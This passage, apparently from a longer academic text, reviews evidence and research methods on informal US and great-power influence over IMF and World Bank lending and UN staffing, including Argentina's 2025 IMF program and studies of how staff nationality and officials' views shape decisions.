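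Country effects deal with the influence of population, but war is harder to account for because it changes over time. A country that has just made peace is more likely to win a Council seat and to get World Bank projects for reconstruction. Lending to it would then rise around the start of its term even if no one was buying its vote. A government may also run for the Council when it is generally more active abroad, or win with the help of a powerful friend that was already preparing to give it more money.

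The end of the term is better evidence than the beginning, because a country can choose when to run but cannot stay longer than two years. There is no reason for reconstruction lending to stop on 31 December of the second year, when the term ends. If lending was already rising in the years just before a country joined, the seat is probably not the cause. Regions that rotate seats strictly among their members offer a cleaner comparison than regions where candidates compete.

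Speeding up approval may also harm projects in ways researchers can measure. Kilby (2025) cites evidence that World Bank projects for Council members turned out worse when the borrower was also in financial distress, and suggests hurried preparation as one explanation. If staff had moved quickly because the projects were unusually sound, the results should have been at least as good as usual.

### Argentina's IMF program in 2025

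Argentina was already the IMF's largest debtor when President Javier Milei, a political ally of President Trump, asked for a new loan. According to the IMF's announcements, its staff and the government reached an agreement on 8 April 2025, and the board approved the program three days later. The program provided $20 billion over four years, with $12 billion available immediately. The IMF planned a first review for June, with a payment of about $2 billion.

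Argentina then missed its June target for foreign reserves. The board completed the review on 31 July, waived the missed target and released the $2 billion about a month later than planned. Argentina held congressional elections on 26 October.

Several of these dates are consistent with political help. The government received 60 percent of a four-year loan at the start, and the missed target delayed the next payment only briefly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent visited Buenos Aires on 14 April, three days after the board's vote, to show support.

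An IMF economist could explain the same dates without politics. Argentina relaxed its currency controls when the program began, and a large first payment protects a country against a run on its currency at that moment. The IMF often grants waivers to countries that miss one target but meet the others, and Argentina had kept its budget under control. The board may have been able to vote only three days after the staff agreement because staff had been negotiating for months and the board already knew the main terms.

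The election does not fit the timing of the IMF's payments to Argentina especially well. The $12 billion arrived more than six months before the vote, and the July payment was much smaller. The most obviously political help came from the US Treasury, which arranged a $20 billion currency swap and bought pesos in October. Trump said that American generosity would depend on the election result. Like the Federal Reserve's swap lines in 2008, this help would not appear in data on IMF lending. Because the vote was for Congress and Milei was not on the ballot, it also would not count as an election in Kersting and Kilby's study.

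Coincidences in a single case are also easy to find after the fact. Suppose twelve randomly scattered dates a year matter to a dominant member, such as summits, elections and UN votes. A payment made on an arbitrary day has about a 60 percent chance of falling within two weeks of at least one of them. Someone who looks for a political event to match a payment in Argentina's program will probably find one.

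A proper test would use every IMF program in which the borrower missed its reserves target at the first review. For each one, the researcher would record the number of days until the next payment, the size of the shortfall and whether the country had met its other conditions. If countries close to the United States typically waited a month and others with similar records waited five months, Argentina's short delay would fit a pattern. If most countries waited about a month, Argentina's delay would be normal, even if the two presidents were friendly.

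## Counting whose nationals hold the posts

Staff schedule reviews, draft loan terms and rate projects, so governments compete to place their own citizens in these posts. The UN Charter forbids UN officials to take instructions from any government, but many governments still expect a compatriot in the right office to give them early information and a sympathetic hearing. Nationality is also easier for researchers to observe than private contact such as telephone calls.

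A count of posts shows which governments succeed in placing people, but not whether those people decide differently from anyone else, which is harder to test and has been studied much less.

### What a fair share would be

The simplest measure is a headcount. According to Parízek and Stephen, in *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations*, the number of Americans on the IMF's professional staff fell from 477 in 2004 to 366 in 2015, while the number of Chinese rose from 43 to 99. These figures show the direction of change, but not whether either country had more posts than it should. For that, a researcher needs a benchmark:

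over-representation = country's share of posts ÷ country's fair share of posts

A result of 1 means a country has its fair share of posts, and 2 means it has twice as much. It is difficult to decide what share is fair. Every member could be due the same number of posts, or the number could depend on population or on what the member pays. The UN combines all three to calculate a "desirable range" for each country. In recent versions, membership counts for 40 percent, population for 5 percent and assessed contributions for 55 percent.

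China and India show how much the choice of benchmark matters. Each has about 18 percent of the world's people, but in 2015 China had about 1.8 percent of the UN's professional staff and India 2.7 percent. When Parízek and Stephen wrote a few years later, China was paying 12 percent of the regular budget and India about 0.8 percent. The UN's fair-share formula gives a weight of 40 percent to an equal share for each of the 193 members (0.52 percent), 5 percent to population and 55 percent to budget contributions. With the later contribution figure, China's fair share is 0.40 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 18 + 0.55 × 12, or 7.7 percent. China paid only about 5 percent of the budget in 2015, so its shortfall on the last two benchmarks was smaller that year than the table shows.

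| Benchmark | China's fair share | China's ratio | India's fair share | India's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each member | 0.5% | 3.5 | 0.5% | 5.2 |
| Population | 18% | 0.10 | 18% | 0.15 |
| Contributions | 12% | 0.15 | 0.8% | 3.4 |
| The UN's weights | 7.7% | 0.23 | 1.5% | 1.7 |

India is badly under-represented relative to its population but comfortably over-represented relative to its contributions. China is under-represented on every benchmark except the equal share. Researchers looking for informal influence should first use the organization's own staffing formula as the benchmark, if it has one, because they want to find what a member gets beyond what the rules give it. At the IMF, the natural comparison is with votes. Americans made up almost a quarter of the professional staff in 2004, when the United States had about 17 percent of the votes, a ratio of about 1.4.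 Some of that excess is probably because the IMF is in Washington, which makes it easier to recruit Americans.

The same problem affects a widely quoted figure about the Security Council. According to *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the five permanent members received over 20 percent of senior UN appointments between 1995 and 2022, though they make up less than 3 percent of the membership. That is almost eight times an equal share per country. But the five also have at least a quarter of the world's people and paid well over a third of the regular budget throughout the period, so they received less than their share by either of those measures. The combined figure also hides large differences among the five. China has most of their population, but Chinese nationals held very few senior posts for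 decades.

Dividing a country's share of posts by its share of world population also makes small countries look extraordinary. Since 1950 Sweden has held 4.3 percent of the senior posts in the UN Secretariat, the UN's central administration, with about 0.1 percent of the world's population, a ratio of around 40. In the 1950s Americans held 20 to 25 percent of the senior posts with about 6 percent of the population, a ratio of about 4. Subtracting the population share instead gives Sweden a surplus of about 4 percentage points and the United States a surplus of 14 to 19. The ratio is useful for asking how well a country does for its size, but a researcher worried about one member dominating the staff should look at the surplus.

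### Senior posts and posts that stay with one country

A head of department has more influence than a junior analyst, so some researchers weight posts by importance. Suppose an organization has ten senior posts. The head's post has a weight of 6, the two deputies' posts have 5 each and the other seven have 2 each, for a total of 30. A country whose nationals are the head and one deputy holds 20 percent of the posts but 37 percent of the total weight (11 of 30). If its two nationals held minor posts instead, its share of the weight would be 13 percent. The weights are a matter of judgment, and because they reflect a post's general importance, they would understate the importance of a mid-level official who handles the one file that a powerful government cares about.

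Another measure is how often a post passes from one national of a country to another. It has an unusually clear benchmark, because the General Assembly resolved in 1992 that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed a compatriot in a senior post. The Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* found at least 30 posts in the top two ranks below the Secretary-General that several nationals of one country had held since 2007. Of these, 23 were in the Secretariat, about 15 percent of its posts at that level. The longest runs were these:

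| Post | Country | Number of people | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of UNICEF, the children's fund | United States | 8 | 1947 |
| Head of the World Food Programme | United States | 6 | 1992 |
| Head of UN peace operations | France | 6 | 1997 |
| Deputy head of the refugee agency | United States | 5 | 1999 |

Americans account for 12 of the 30 posts in the list and Britons for five. Since 2007, British nationals have also run humanitarian affairs, and Chinese nationals have run economic and social affairs. The Center on International Cooperation attributes this to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, who deliberately gave particular posts to particular countries when he took office in 2007, and to his successor, António Guterres, who kept the arrangement.

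The longest runs are very unlikely to be due to chance. If each new head of peace operations had a 10 percent chance of being French, five French successors in a row would occur about once in 100,000 times. But ten of the 30 entries are runs of only two people, and among so many senior posts a few such pairs would occur by chance. Some runs also have practical explanations. Eight Ethiopians in a row commanded the UN force in Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, and Ethiopia supplied most of its troops.

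### Who has run the UN Secretariat since 1947

*Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker 2014) assumes that every government competes for senior posts in the UN Secretariat, so the nationalities of the people who hold them show which governments have power. Novosad and Werker identified the nationality of the people in roughly 80 of the most senior posts in each year from 1947 to 2007. Two consultants with decades of UN experience scored the importance of each post, but weighting the posts by these scores made no real difference to the findings.

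Sweden, Norway, Finland, New Zealand and Ireland held the most posts relative to their populations. The American share of posts was over 30 percent in the earliest years, fell until about 1980 and then stabilized. China's share averaged about 1 percent. Citizens of other rich democracies, not of rising powers, took the posts that Americans lost. As a result, Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together held 41 percent of the posts in 1965 and 45 percent in 2005, while their share of the world's population fell from 18 to 13 percent.

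Novosad and Werker then used a regression to see which countries win posts. The Charter requires the UN to hire for competence and integrity, so they controlled for each country's number of university graduates and level of corruption. They also included dues, population, military spending, foreign aid, wealth and democracy. The most reliable predictor was diplomatic effort, measured by the number of embassies a country runs abroad. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by 1 percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Diplomatic effort apparently helps countries win posts, although a government that is becoming more active abroad may also have more citizens who want to work at the UN.

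The United States may not mind losing a post to a Canadian if the two governments want the same things. Novosad and Werker therefore built a measure that also gives a country credit for posts that its friends hold:

staff closeness to the US = sum over all countries of (share of posts × similarity to the US)

A country's similarity to the United States comes from General Assembly votes and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose Americans hold 10 percent of the posts, allies with a similarity of 0.5 hold 40 percent, and countries with a similarity of −0.4 hold the rest. The staff's closeness to the United States is 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.10. The benchmark uses shares of world population instead of shares of posts. If Americans are 4 percent of the world's people, the allies 10 percent and everyone else 86 percent, the benchmark is −0.25. The staff are 0.35 closer to the United States than the world's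 population is.

By this measure the United States lost nothing between 1965 and 1980, because its allies took over the posts it gave up. After that its score fell below zero. Novosad and Werker found that the decline almost disappears if they hold every country's similarity to the United States at its 1950 level, so it came from allies voting differently, not from the loss of more posts. Throughout the period, the staff remained closer to the United States than the world's population was.

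The difference between the staff and the world population is more certain than the decline after 1980, because changes in the Assembly's agenda affect the scores of both groups. The similarity score is the agreement share on another scale, so it is just as sensitive to those changes. The method also assumes that officials share their government's views, which the data on posts cannot confirm.

### What happens when a country's national runs an agency

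A more recent study tested whether holding a senior post at a UN agency leads to more posts for the same country. The researchers collected staff numbers by nationality for 25 agencies from 1996 to 2022 and recorded when a country's national was the head or a deputy head. The outcome was the yearly growth in a country's professional staff at an agency. The equation included an effect for each pair of country and agency, so it compared, for example, France's staff growth at UNESCO in years with a French leader to its growth there in other years. It also included year effects and controls such as national income, education and the size of the country's existing contingent.

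In the year after a country held a leading post in an agency, its professional staff there grew about 4 percentage points faster than it otherwise would have. A country with 100 professionals in the agency would gain about four extra people in a year. The researchers calculate that it would gain about 20 over five years, but that assumes the effect stays constant, and in some of their estimates it weakens after the first year. A country with ten professionals there would wait more than two years for one extra person.

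The researchers found no effect on general service staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally for support work. They also found no unusual growth in a country's staff before one of its nationals was appointed leader. This makes it less likely that a country first builds up its staff and then wins the leadership, though it doesn't rule out that a government decides to invest in an agency and begins by campaigning for the top post.

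The researchers proposed two ways that having a national in charge of an agency could increase a country's staff there. The first is money. Countries with a national in charge gave larger voluntary contributions, and larger contributions were associated with more professional staff from that country. Donors can often nominate people for the programs they finance with earmarked funds. The second is contact between the agency and the leader's government, measured by counting cooperative events in a database of news reports. These events also increased when a country's national led the agency, and they predicted more staff from that country.

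Neither result proves that the leader caused the money or the contact to increase. Governments sometimes promise aid to win votes for their candidate, known as bringing a dowry. If that happened here, a single decision to spend more could explain the post, the contributions and the extra staff. The effect was larger in agencies that depend mostly on voluntary money, as expected under the first channel, but the difference was not statistically significant.

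The effect weakened after 2010 among rich countries but became significant among developing countries. Countries that vote like the leader's country at the UN also gained professional staff, even when they did not share a language with it. A powerful government could therefore gain friendly staff without any increase in the number of its own nationals, and a count of those nationals would miss this.

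### The people that staff tables leave out

Most studies of the UN system, including the one on 25 agencies, use tables from its Chief Executives Board (CEB), where the heads of UN organizations meet. CEB's *Personnel Statistics* (2025) covers only people with appointments of a year or more. Consultants, often on short contracts, make up a large part of the UN workforce, but the official data do not cover them consistently.

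Leaving out consultants can greatly understate a country's share of the workforce. An agency might have 1,000 staff, 100 of them from the dominant member, and 500 consultants, 200 of them from the same country. The staff tables would show 10 percent, but the country would supply 300 of the 1,500 people doing the work, or 20 percent. The rules for choosing consultants also leave more room for pressure than the rules for staff. *Looking for advice*, a study of consulting contracts financed by the World Bank, found that the formal selection requirements leave room for pressure from the governments that receive the aid, so the pressure need not come from a great power.

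Governments also pay for some staff directly. Under the Junior Professional Officer program, a donor sponsors young professionals, originally its own citizens, to work in an international organization for a fixed term. Several donors now also sponsor candidates from poorer countries. A nationality count credits these posts to the poorer countries, although richer ones finance them. To detect this, a researcher needs to know who pays each salary as well as each person's nationality.

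Secondment, in which a government lends an official to an organization, makes the problem worse because the official expects to return to working for that government. The nationality of the person in charge may also reveal little, as with the UN commission that searched for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s. A Swede and then an Australian directed it, so a table of directors by nationality would not have shown any US role. But the deputy was a former US State Department official, and according to press reports, the CIA used the commission's equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications.

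Nationality may also be the wrong thing to count. Kharitonova and Bunina (2025) recorded where senior officials in the UN system had studied, because they reasoned that country of education matters as well as nationality. An Indian economist with an American doctorate and twenty years in Washington is counted as Indian, but may see a debt crisis much as an American colleague would.

### Whether nationality changes decisions

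Specialists in public administration distinguish passive representation, in which staff have the same origins as the people they serve, from active representation, in which they act for those people. Counts of posts measure only the passive kind. *Unpacking the Bureaucratic Representation–Legitimacy Relationship in International Organizations* (Badache, 2022) reports mixed findings from decades of research, mostly in national public services, on whether passive representation leads to active representation.

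There is plenty of anecdotal evidence that governments and private parties seek help from compatriots who work in international organizations. The committee that investigated the UN's oil-for-food program in Iraq reported in 2005 that private parties commonly asked staff from their own country for help. During the Cold War, a US Senate committee claimed that the 800 Soviet citizens on the UN staff reported to the Soviet missions and that about a quarter were intelligence officers. The accusation came from a rival government and may have been exaggerated. If it was even partly true, the Soviet Union had more control over its nationals than other countries did, although it was almost never over-represented in the senior posts that Novosad and Werker counted. The same number of posts can therefore give governments very different amounts of influence, depending on what they can demand of their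 citizens.

Anecdotes tend to record the worst cases, so a test should compare similar decisions by officials of different nationalities. Procurement suits this because each contract is a separate decision with a recorded winner. In *Divided loyalties?*, Heinzel (2022) compared more than 50,000 procurement decisions in 1,729 World Bank projects, some under Bank staff working in their home countries and others under expatriates. The concern is that officials working at home may feel loyal to local firms and politicians as well as to the Bank.

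Suppose local firms win 55 of every 100 contracts when the supervisor is a national of the borrowing country and 40 when the supervisor is an expatriate. The gap could be favoritism, but a national may also know which local firms can do the work and encourage them to bid. Prices, the number of bidders and the quality of the finished work would help distinguish these explanations. If nationals choose more local firms and the projects cost less, favoritism is an unlikely explanation. This comparison also concerns only loyalty to the borrower, so it can't show whether American staff favor American interests in other countries.

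### Following one official from country to country

*Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, by Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, tests the influence of individual IMF staff. A mission chief leads the negotiations with each borrower and drafts the conditions. The study covers 835 mission chiefs from 1980 to 2016 and 15,790 loan conditions, which the researchers read and sorted by political direction.

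The difficulty is that strict officials may simply have had difficult countries. Lang and colleagues solved it by borrowing a method from research on courts, where a judge who gives long sentences in one set of cases tends to give them in others. Mission chiefs usually stay with a country for two or three years and then move to another, so their records can be compared across countries. The method has three steps:

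1. Estimate how many conditions each country would normally receive in each year, using country effects and year effects.
2. Measure how far each mission chief departed from that norm, leaving out the country under study.
3. Test whether the chief's record elsewhere predicts the conditions in the country that was left out.

One chief in the data was responsible for Jamaica, then Chile and then Argentina. Suppose Jamaica would normally have had 20 conditions but received 24, and Chile would normally have had 30 but received 33. The chief was then 20 percent above the norm in Jamaica and 10 percent above it in Chile, or about 15 percent on average. If Argentina also received more conditions than usual, and the same happened with most other strict chiefs, strictness would follow the chief and not the country. The average has to exclude Argentina because its own conditions would otherwise help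 to predict themselves.

The main tests use the 198 chiefs who had at least three missions. When a chief's record elsewhere was one standard deviation stricter than average, the current program had about 6 percent more conditions, or roughly two more. A similar difference in a chief's preference for tax increases was associated with about 13 percent more conditions that raised taxes, and a similar difference in preference for free markets was associated with about 5 percent more conditions that opened markets. Chiefs had no measurable effect on limits on public spending, which most IMF programs include anyway.

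Bolivia's 1998 program began under an economist trained at Yale and had no market-opening conditions. A chief trained at the University of Chicago took over in 1999, immediately added several, including the privatization of state companies, and later added market-opening conditions in Peru. In the full data, chiefs from American universities where economists favor a larger role for government set fewer spending limits and fewer market-opening conditions than other chiefs. Chiefs from universities known for free-market economics did not differ significantly from the rest. Lang and colleagues point out that students choose their universities, so a chief's education may reflect their views instead of causing them.

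The method would fail if the IMF sent strict officials to countries that needed strictness. Lang and colleagues found that a country's economic and political situation did not predict the views of its next mission chief. They could test only the factors they had measured, but the IMF seems to assign people mainly by career stage and availability.

They also expected individual views to matter less where the United States has strong interests, because Washington would then step in. In the half of the data with the countries that voted most like the United States, the chief's effect was 0.064 and not statistically significant. In the other half it was 0.115 and significant. This is only weak evidence that the staff are left alone only in unimportant cases. The gap between the estimates is 0.051, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the effect may well be the same in both halves.

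Lang and colleagues found that the person in charge matters, which makes it reasonable to care about who gets hired. But the differences they identified were in economic views, and they did not test nationality. An American from Chicago and an American from Harvard may pull a program in opposite directions, and a nationality count would not distinguish them.

Their design could nevertheless test nationality. A researcher would compare programs in the same country under American and other mission chiefs, and ask whether American chiefs are easier on countries friendly to Washington:

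conditions = *b*₁ × American chief + *b*₂ × (American chief × alignment) + *b*₃ × alignment + controls + country effect + year effect + error

If *b*₁ alone differs from zero, American chiefs are stricter or more lenient than others, with friends and non-friends alike. Informal influence through nationality would produce a negative *b*₂, meaning that American chiefs ease terms for friends more than other chiefs do. If *b*₂ is zero while *b*₃ is negative, friends get easier terms whoever is in charge, and any influence must work in another way, such as staff of every nationality anticipating American wishes.

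### Other reasons to hire a country's nationals

Badache describes three explanations for who gets hired. Governments want power over the organization, the organization needs people who know the countries where it works, and a staff drawn from the whole membership makes the organization look legitimate. These explanations predict different hiring patterns, so a researcher can sometimes tell them apart.

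If an agency hires for local knowledge, a country's nationals should be most numerous in the field offices and regional desks that deal with that country, and their numbers should rise and fall with the agency's work there. Local knowledge would explain a large Kenyan contingent in a program for East Africa, but a large contingent from a rich donor in the headquarters budget office would need another explanation.

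If international organizations hire to gain legitimacy, each country should move toward its fair share of posts over time, especially posts that outsiders notice. The United Nations tracks which members are unrepresented or under-represented and works with their governments to recruit more of their citizens. Badache interviewed 46 diplomats, UN staff and recruitment experts, and the diplomats saw a balanced staff as democratic, fair and good for the organization's expertise. Pressure to diversify may explain why leaders from developing countries brought in more compatriots after 2010, because their countries had held too few posts and agencies had reason to hire their citizens.

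The Nordic countries, all small, rich democracies, may owe their many posts to a reputation for honesty, in which case other governments gave them the posts willingly. Novosad and Werker found that neutrality in foreign policy did not predict a larger share, but that doesn't settle whether a reputation for honesty does. Even if Sweden never sought power at the UN, its nationals had the opportunity to shape what the UN did.

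Nationality counts are better evidence that a member is pursuing influence when several signs coincide: the member has more nationals on staff than the organization's own formula provides for, they are concentrated in offices that control money or agendas, they succeed one another, and the rise in their number follows the member's contributions. A low count is much weaker evidence that influence is absent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2010 that Americans were under-represented at the UN agencies it reviewed. GAO's *State Department Should Better Assess Its Efforts to Increase Employment of Americans* describes global competitors as placing more of their citizens at UN agencies to expand their influence. Yet Americans ran UNICEF and the World Food Programme throughout those years.

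## Ruling out other explanations

Loans, payments and posts that favor friends of the United States are consistent with informal American influence, but other causes could produce the same patterns. The large shareholders may act jointly, officials may favor governments that share their economic beliefs, and companies may press for payments on projects they work on. Each of these explanations also predicts something that American dominance does not, so researchers can test them against each other.

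### Joint control by the largest shareholders

Because the G5 vote so much alike at the UN, a score for alignment with the United States can't distinguish American influence from joint control by all five. *Master or Servant?* (Copelovitch 2008) separated the two by looking at how unequal the five countries' stakes in a borrower were. If the United States ran the IMF alone, the other four countries' stakes should not affect a loan, whereas under joint control a loan should depend on how far the five countries' interests agreed.

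He studied 197 short-term IMF loans to 47 middle-income countries from 1984 to 2003. The loans ranged in size from 15 percent of the borrower's quota to more than 1,900 percent. He measured the G5's stakes by how much their commercial banks had lent to the borrower and by how closely each of the five countries' UN votes matched the borrower's. For each measure, he calculated the overall stake and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

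Suppose banks from the five countries have lent a borrower $10 billion. If each country's banks lent $2 billion, the coefficient is 0. If American banks lent all of it, the coefficient is 224 percent, the highest possible value. A split of $6 billion, $2 billion, $1 billion, $1 billion and nothing gives 117 percent, about the average in Copelovitch's data.

IMF loans were smaller when the five countries' bank lending was more unequal. Copelovitch attributes this to bargaining: governments whose banks have little at stake worry that a rescue will encourage careless lending, so they agree only to a smaller loan. But loans were larger when the borrower's UN votes were closer to some of the five than to others. He attributes this to the governments trading support for each other's friends. Both effects appeared only when the five countries' combined stake was at or above the median. He infers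 that the staff had more freedom when the stake was smaller.

The result for bank lending is evidence against control by the United States alone, and so is the finding that loans were larger when German or French banks, not just American ones, held a bigger share of the debt. The result for UN votes supports joint control less strongly, because Copelovitch did not predict whether disagreement would make loans larger or smaller, so his theory would have fit either outcome. Disagreement among the five also made almost no difference to the number of conditions.

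Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, object that the idea of joint control leaves out American officials' daily contact with IMF staff. They point to Argentina's program of December 2000, which only the United States favored but the rest of the G7 accepted. Such cases are informative because the large members disagreed and one prevailed. But a researcher who looks only at loans that mattered to Washington will find mostly American victories. A fair count would include every disagreement, including the one over Thailand in 1997, when Japan wanted generous treatment and the rest of the G5 were less enthusiastic.

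### Shared economic beliefs

Nelson (2014) argues in *Playing Favorites* that IMF staff favor governments whose officials think as they do. He describes the IMF's outlook as neoliberal, meaning roughly that it favors free markets and a limited economic role for the state. He collected biographies of more than 2,000 policymakers in ninety developing countries to estimate the proportion of each government's top economic officials who shared this outlook. Across 486 IMF programs from 1980 to 2000, governments with a higher proportion of such officials received larger loans with fewer conditions, and the IMF enforced those conditions less strictly.

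A government's economic beliefs are easy to confuse with its alignment with the United States, because a government that appoints free-market economists may also vote with Washington. Suppose the IMF ignores UN votes and sets 15 conditions for governments that share its beliefs and 21 for those that don't. If 80 percent of America's friends and 20 percent of other countries share the IMF's beliefs, friends will average 16.2 conditions and the others 19.8. Anyone who compared the two groups without accounting for beliefs would find a gap of 3.6 conditions and could mistake it for American influence.

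Researchers can control for economic beliefs, and the most useful cases are those where only beliefs or only votes change. For example, a new finance minister may hold different economic views while the country's UN votes stay the same. If the IMF's terms change when the minister does, beliefs are the better explanation.

Easier terms for like-minded governments may not be favoritism, though. Officials who agree with a program may be more likely to carry it out, so an IMF economist could reasonably ask them for fewer promises. Researchers could check by comparing later results. If like-minded governments received more waivers and then did worse than others with similar economies, the IMF was too generous to them.

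Controlling for beliefs can also hide real influence. If the United States shaped the IMF's economic outlook, the IMF's favoritism toward like-minded governments is one way American influence operates. Nelson assumes the outlook stayed the same from 1980 to 2000, so his comparison can't show where it came from.

### Companies that want to be paid

When a World Bank project goes badly, the Bank can hold back money to press the government to keep its promises, which may leave the contractor unpaid. Malik and Stone, in *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending*, describe how an American contractor might get the money released. It contacts a member of Congress, whose office passes the request to the Treasury. The Treasury needs votes in Congress and has little reason to refuse, so the US director's office at the Bank asks about the payment. The Bank's staff find it easier to release the money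 than to argue with the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder.

To test this, Malik and Stone measured how well projects had actually done. Their assistants read the Bank's completion reports on 4,206 projects and scored each objective from 0 to 4. For example, one project aimed to raise primary school enrollment in Calcutta from 25 to 30 percent and reached 29, which earned it a 3. The main analysis covers 1,167 projects, 28 percent of which had a contractor connected to one of the world's 500 largest companies. It compares projects with similar performance and similar official ratings, and includes country and year effects.

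The table shows how many percentage points more of its loan a project received if it had such a contractor. Companies with management duties have more to lose if a project fails. As before, an asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level and a dagger at the 10 percent level.

| Contractor's home country | Any contractor | Contractor with management duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | +2.7* | +7.2* |
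| United States | +2.6† | +10.1* |
| Japan | +3.3† | +7.6 |
| France | +0.7 | +4.8 |
| Germany | −2.3 | +2.6 |
| United Kingdom | −1.5 | +9.0 |

Projects with a large company in a management role met fewer of their objectives, which suggests that large companies did not attract more money simply because they were competent. The official ratings of these projects were about a third of a point higher, on a six-point scale, than their performance justified. Malik and Stone also tested total foreign investment, in case something about countries that attract investors explained the pattern, and found no effect.

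The differences between nationalities are less certain. Malik and Stone conclude that only American and Japanese companies have this influence, because their governments have the most power at the Bank. But the American and French estimates for all contractors differ by only 1.9 points, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.7. Only about 2 percent of the projects, or roughly 25, had a large company in a management role, and about nine of those companies were American. The most striking number in the table therefore depends on a handful of projects.

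Malik and Stone then tested whether the companies were a proxy for American foreign policy. They used five measures: US aid, all UN votes, important UN votes, a Security Council seat and a seat on the Bank's board. They estimated two versions of the equation for each measure. Only one of the ten estimates was significant, and it did not hold up in further tests.

Malik and Stone's result and Kilby's evidence that friends of the United States are paid faster can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Malik and Stone measured how much of its loan a project eventually received, not how soon the money arrived. Half of their projects received more than 99 percent of the money, so there was little room for politics to change the total.

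Full payment is common, so it is weak evidence of a favor in any individual case. MWH Global, an American engineering company, worked on thirteen of the Bank's projects. Eleven received all their money, although the average rating was slightly below "moderately satisfactory". The company paid lobbyists $170,000 between 2006 and 2008, but nobody knows whether they raised the Bank's projects with officials.

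From the other members' point of view, a corporate explanation does not rule out US influence. In Malik and Stone's account, the company succeeds because the US government has influence it can use on the company's behalf. But this influence would appear in contract records, not in UN votes.

### Banks that lobby in two directions

Earlier studies disagreed about how American banks affect the terms of IMF loans. Some linked the banks to stricter conditions, such as opening the financial sector to foreigners, and others to easier terms for countries that owed the banks money. Park and Stone suggest that banks have both effects. In normal times, banks lobby for particular reforms that help them get repaid or enter a market. In a crisis, they lobby Congress and the administration on many subjects at once, which creates pressure for a quick rescue and weakens the IMF's bargaining position.

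They tested this with the reports that lobbyists must file under US law. More lobbying on banking was associated with more IMF conditions the following year, while more lobbying overall, or of the House of Representatives, was associated with fewer. Lobbying by companies outside finance had no comparable effect, nor did lobbying at other times.

The idea would explain why a study of average effects might find that banks make no difference, but the evidence is preliminary. The estimates come from an early draft, rest on 67 observations, and do not yet account for differences between countries in IMF programs and those outside them. Some of the effects are implausibly large. An average amount of lobbying on banking was associated with 85 extra labor-market conditions, more than one and a half times the number in a typical program. Park and Stone repeated the tests using only companies that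 had invested in borrowing countries, but the banking estimates are exactly double the originals, with an identical fit. This happens when two variables rise and fall in exact proportion, so the repetition adds no independent evidence. A crisis could also cause both the broad lobbying and the easier terms, even if the lobbying had no effect.

### Whether the effects follow politics in Washington

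If American officials cause a pattern, it should change when their reasons for intervening change. A president needs Congress to approve foreign aid, but the Treasury can press the World Bank without congressional approval. Kersting and Kilby therefore expected more influence at the Bank in years of divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress. They repeated four earlier studies of the Bank, separating divided years from the rest.

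The table shows three of the results. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5 percent level.

| Result | Divided government | One party in control |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in payments for a 10-point higher UN concession score | 5.2%* | 2.6% |
| Increase in a project's rating if the country has a Security Council seat | 0.29 points* | 0.06 points |
| Extra months by which an approaching election speeds payments for each 10 points of alignment, if the whole wait falls in the year before the vote | 6.4* | 1.1 |

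In the fourth study, Kilby's pattern of stricter enforcement for countries that were not friends of the United States appeared only in years of divided government. When one party was in control, there was no sign that the Bank enforced its conditions on any country. That comparison is weak evidence about favoritism because it has only 223 observations and includes few countries that were not friends.

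The pattern is hard to explain without the influence of American officials. A borrower's wealth, the competence of its ministries and the beliefs of the Bank's staff do not change because a party loses the House of Representatives, and the G5's joint interests should not change much either.

But a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that none of the gaps between the two columns is statistically significant on its own. Kersting and Kilby claim only that years of divided government produced the earlier findings. They rely on the same pattern appearing in all four studies, but the studies are not independent because they cover many of the same years. One party controlled the White House and both chambers mainly in 1993–94 and 2003–06, so other features of those years could also explain the difference. The theory also assumes that Congress has little say over daily business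 at the Bank, but Kersting and Kilby cite the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, who argues that executive agencies often do more at the Bank than Congress requires, to avoid trouble over their budgets.

### Whether another member matters where it leads

Comparing organizations led by different countries can show whether the United States is special or whether good borrowers do well everywhere. The Asian Development Bank suits this test because all its presidents have been Japanese and many of its borrowers also borrow from the World Bank. Researchers could compare how both banks treat the same country in the same year. If a country aligns more closely with Japan and its payments from the Asian Development Bank speed up while those from the World Bank do not, a more efficient finance ministry can't be the reason. The test is imperfect because the United States holds as many shares in the Asian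 Development Bank as Japan does.

Japan's position at the World Bank and the IMF offers a similar comparison. Malik and Stone recount that Japan sought more power in both during the 1980s and was more successful at the Bank, where it could threaten to move its contributions into its own aid program. Consistent with this, Japanese contractors were associated with higher World Bank payments, while in Copelovitch's study a larger share of debt owed to Japanese banks was not associated with larger IMF loans. The two studies measure different things in different years, so the match is only suggestive.

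Leadership can also change within one organization. According to Park and Stone, the Obama administration deliberately stayed in the background for most of the euro crisis, partly because a Greek default mainly threatened European banks. Germany took the lead behind the scenes in the negotiations over Greece's rescues in 2010 and 2012. Later the United States became more assertive, and in 2015 the IMF, with firm American support, refused to lend to Greece again unless the Europeans granted substantial debt relief. A study that measured only closeness to Washington would have missed Germany's influence.

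### Whether a client can gain leverage

A member that is a large customer might have influence over an organization that depends on it, even without many votes. In the draft paper *Hidden Dragon?*, Kersting and Kilby (2020) propose that such influence is one reason China still borrows from the World Bank although it could easily borrow elsewhere. By June 2019, the Bank had supported 430 projects in China with $63.4 billion. China accounted for as much as 17 percent of new lending by the Bank's main arm in 1996, and for 7 to 8 percent in more recent years. Interest from such loans pays for the Bank's operations, and reliable large borrowers help it keep its top credit rating. China could threaten to cancel projects or stop asking for new ones.

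Some episodes fit the idea. China's borrowing fell sharply in the 2002 financial year, after the Bank withdrew from a Chinese poverty project that its inspection panel had criticized. Staff recalled that when a president of the Bank cut lending for power projects in the 1990s, it fell quickly everywhere except in China.

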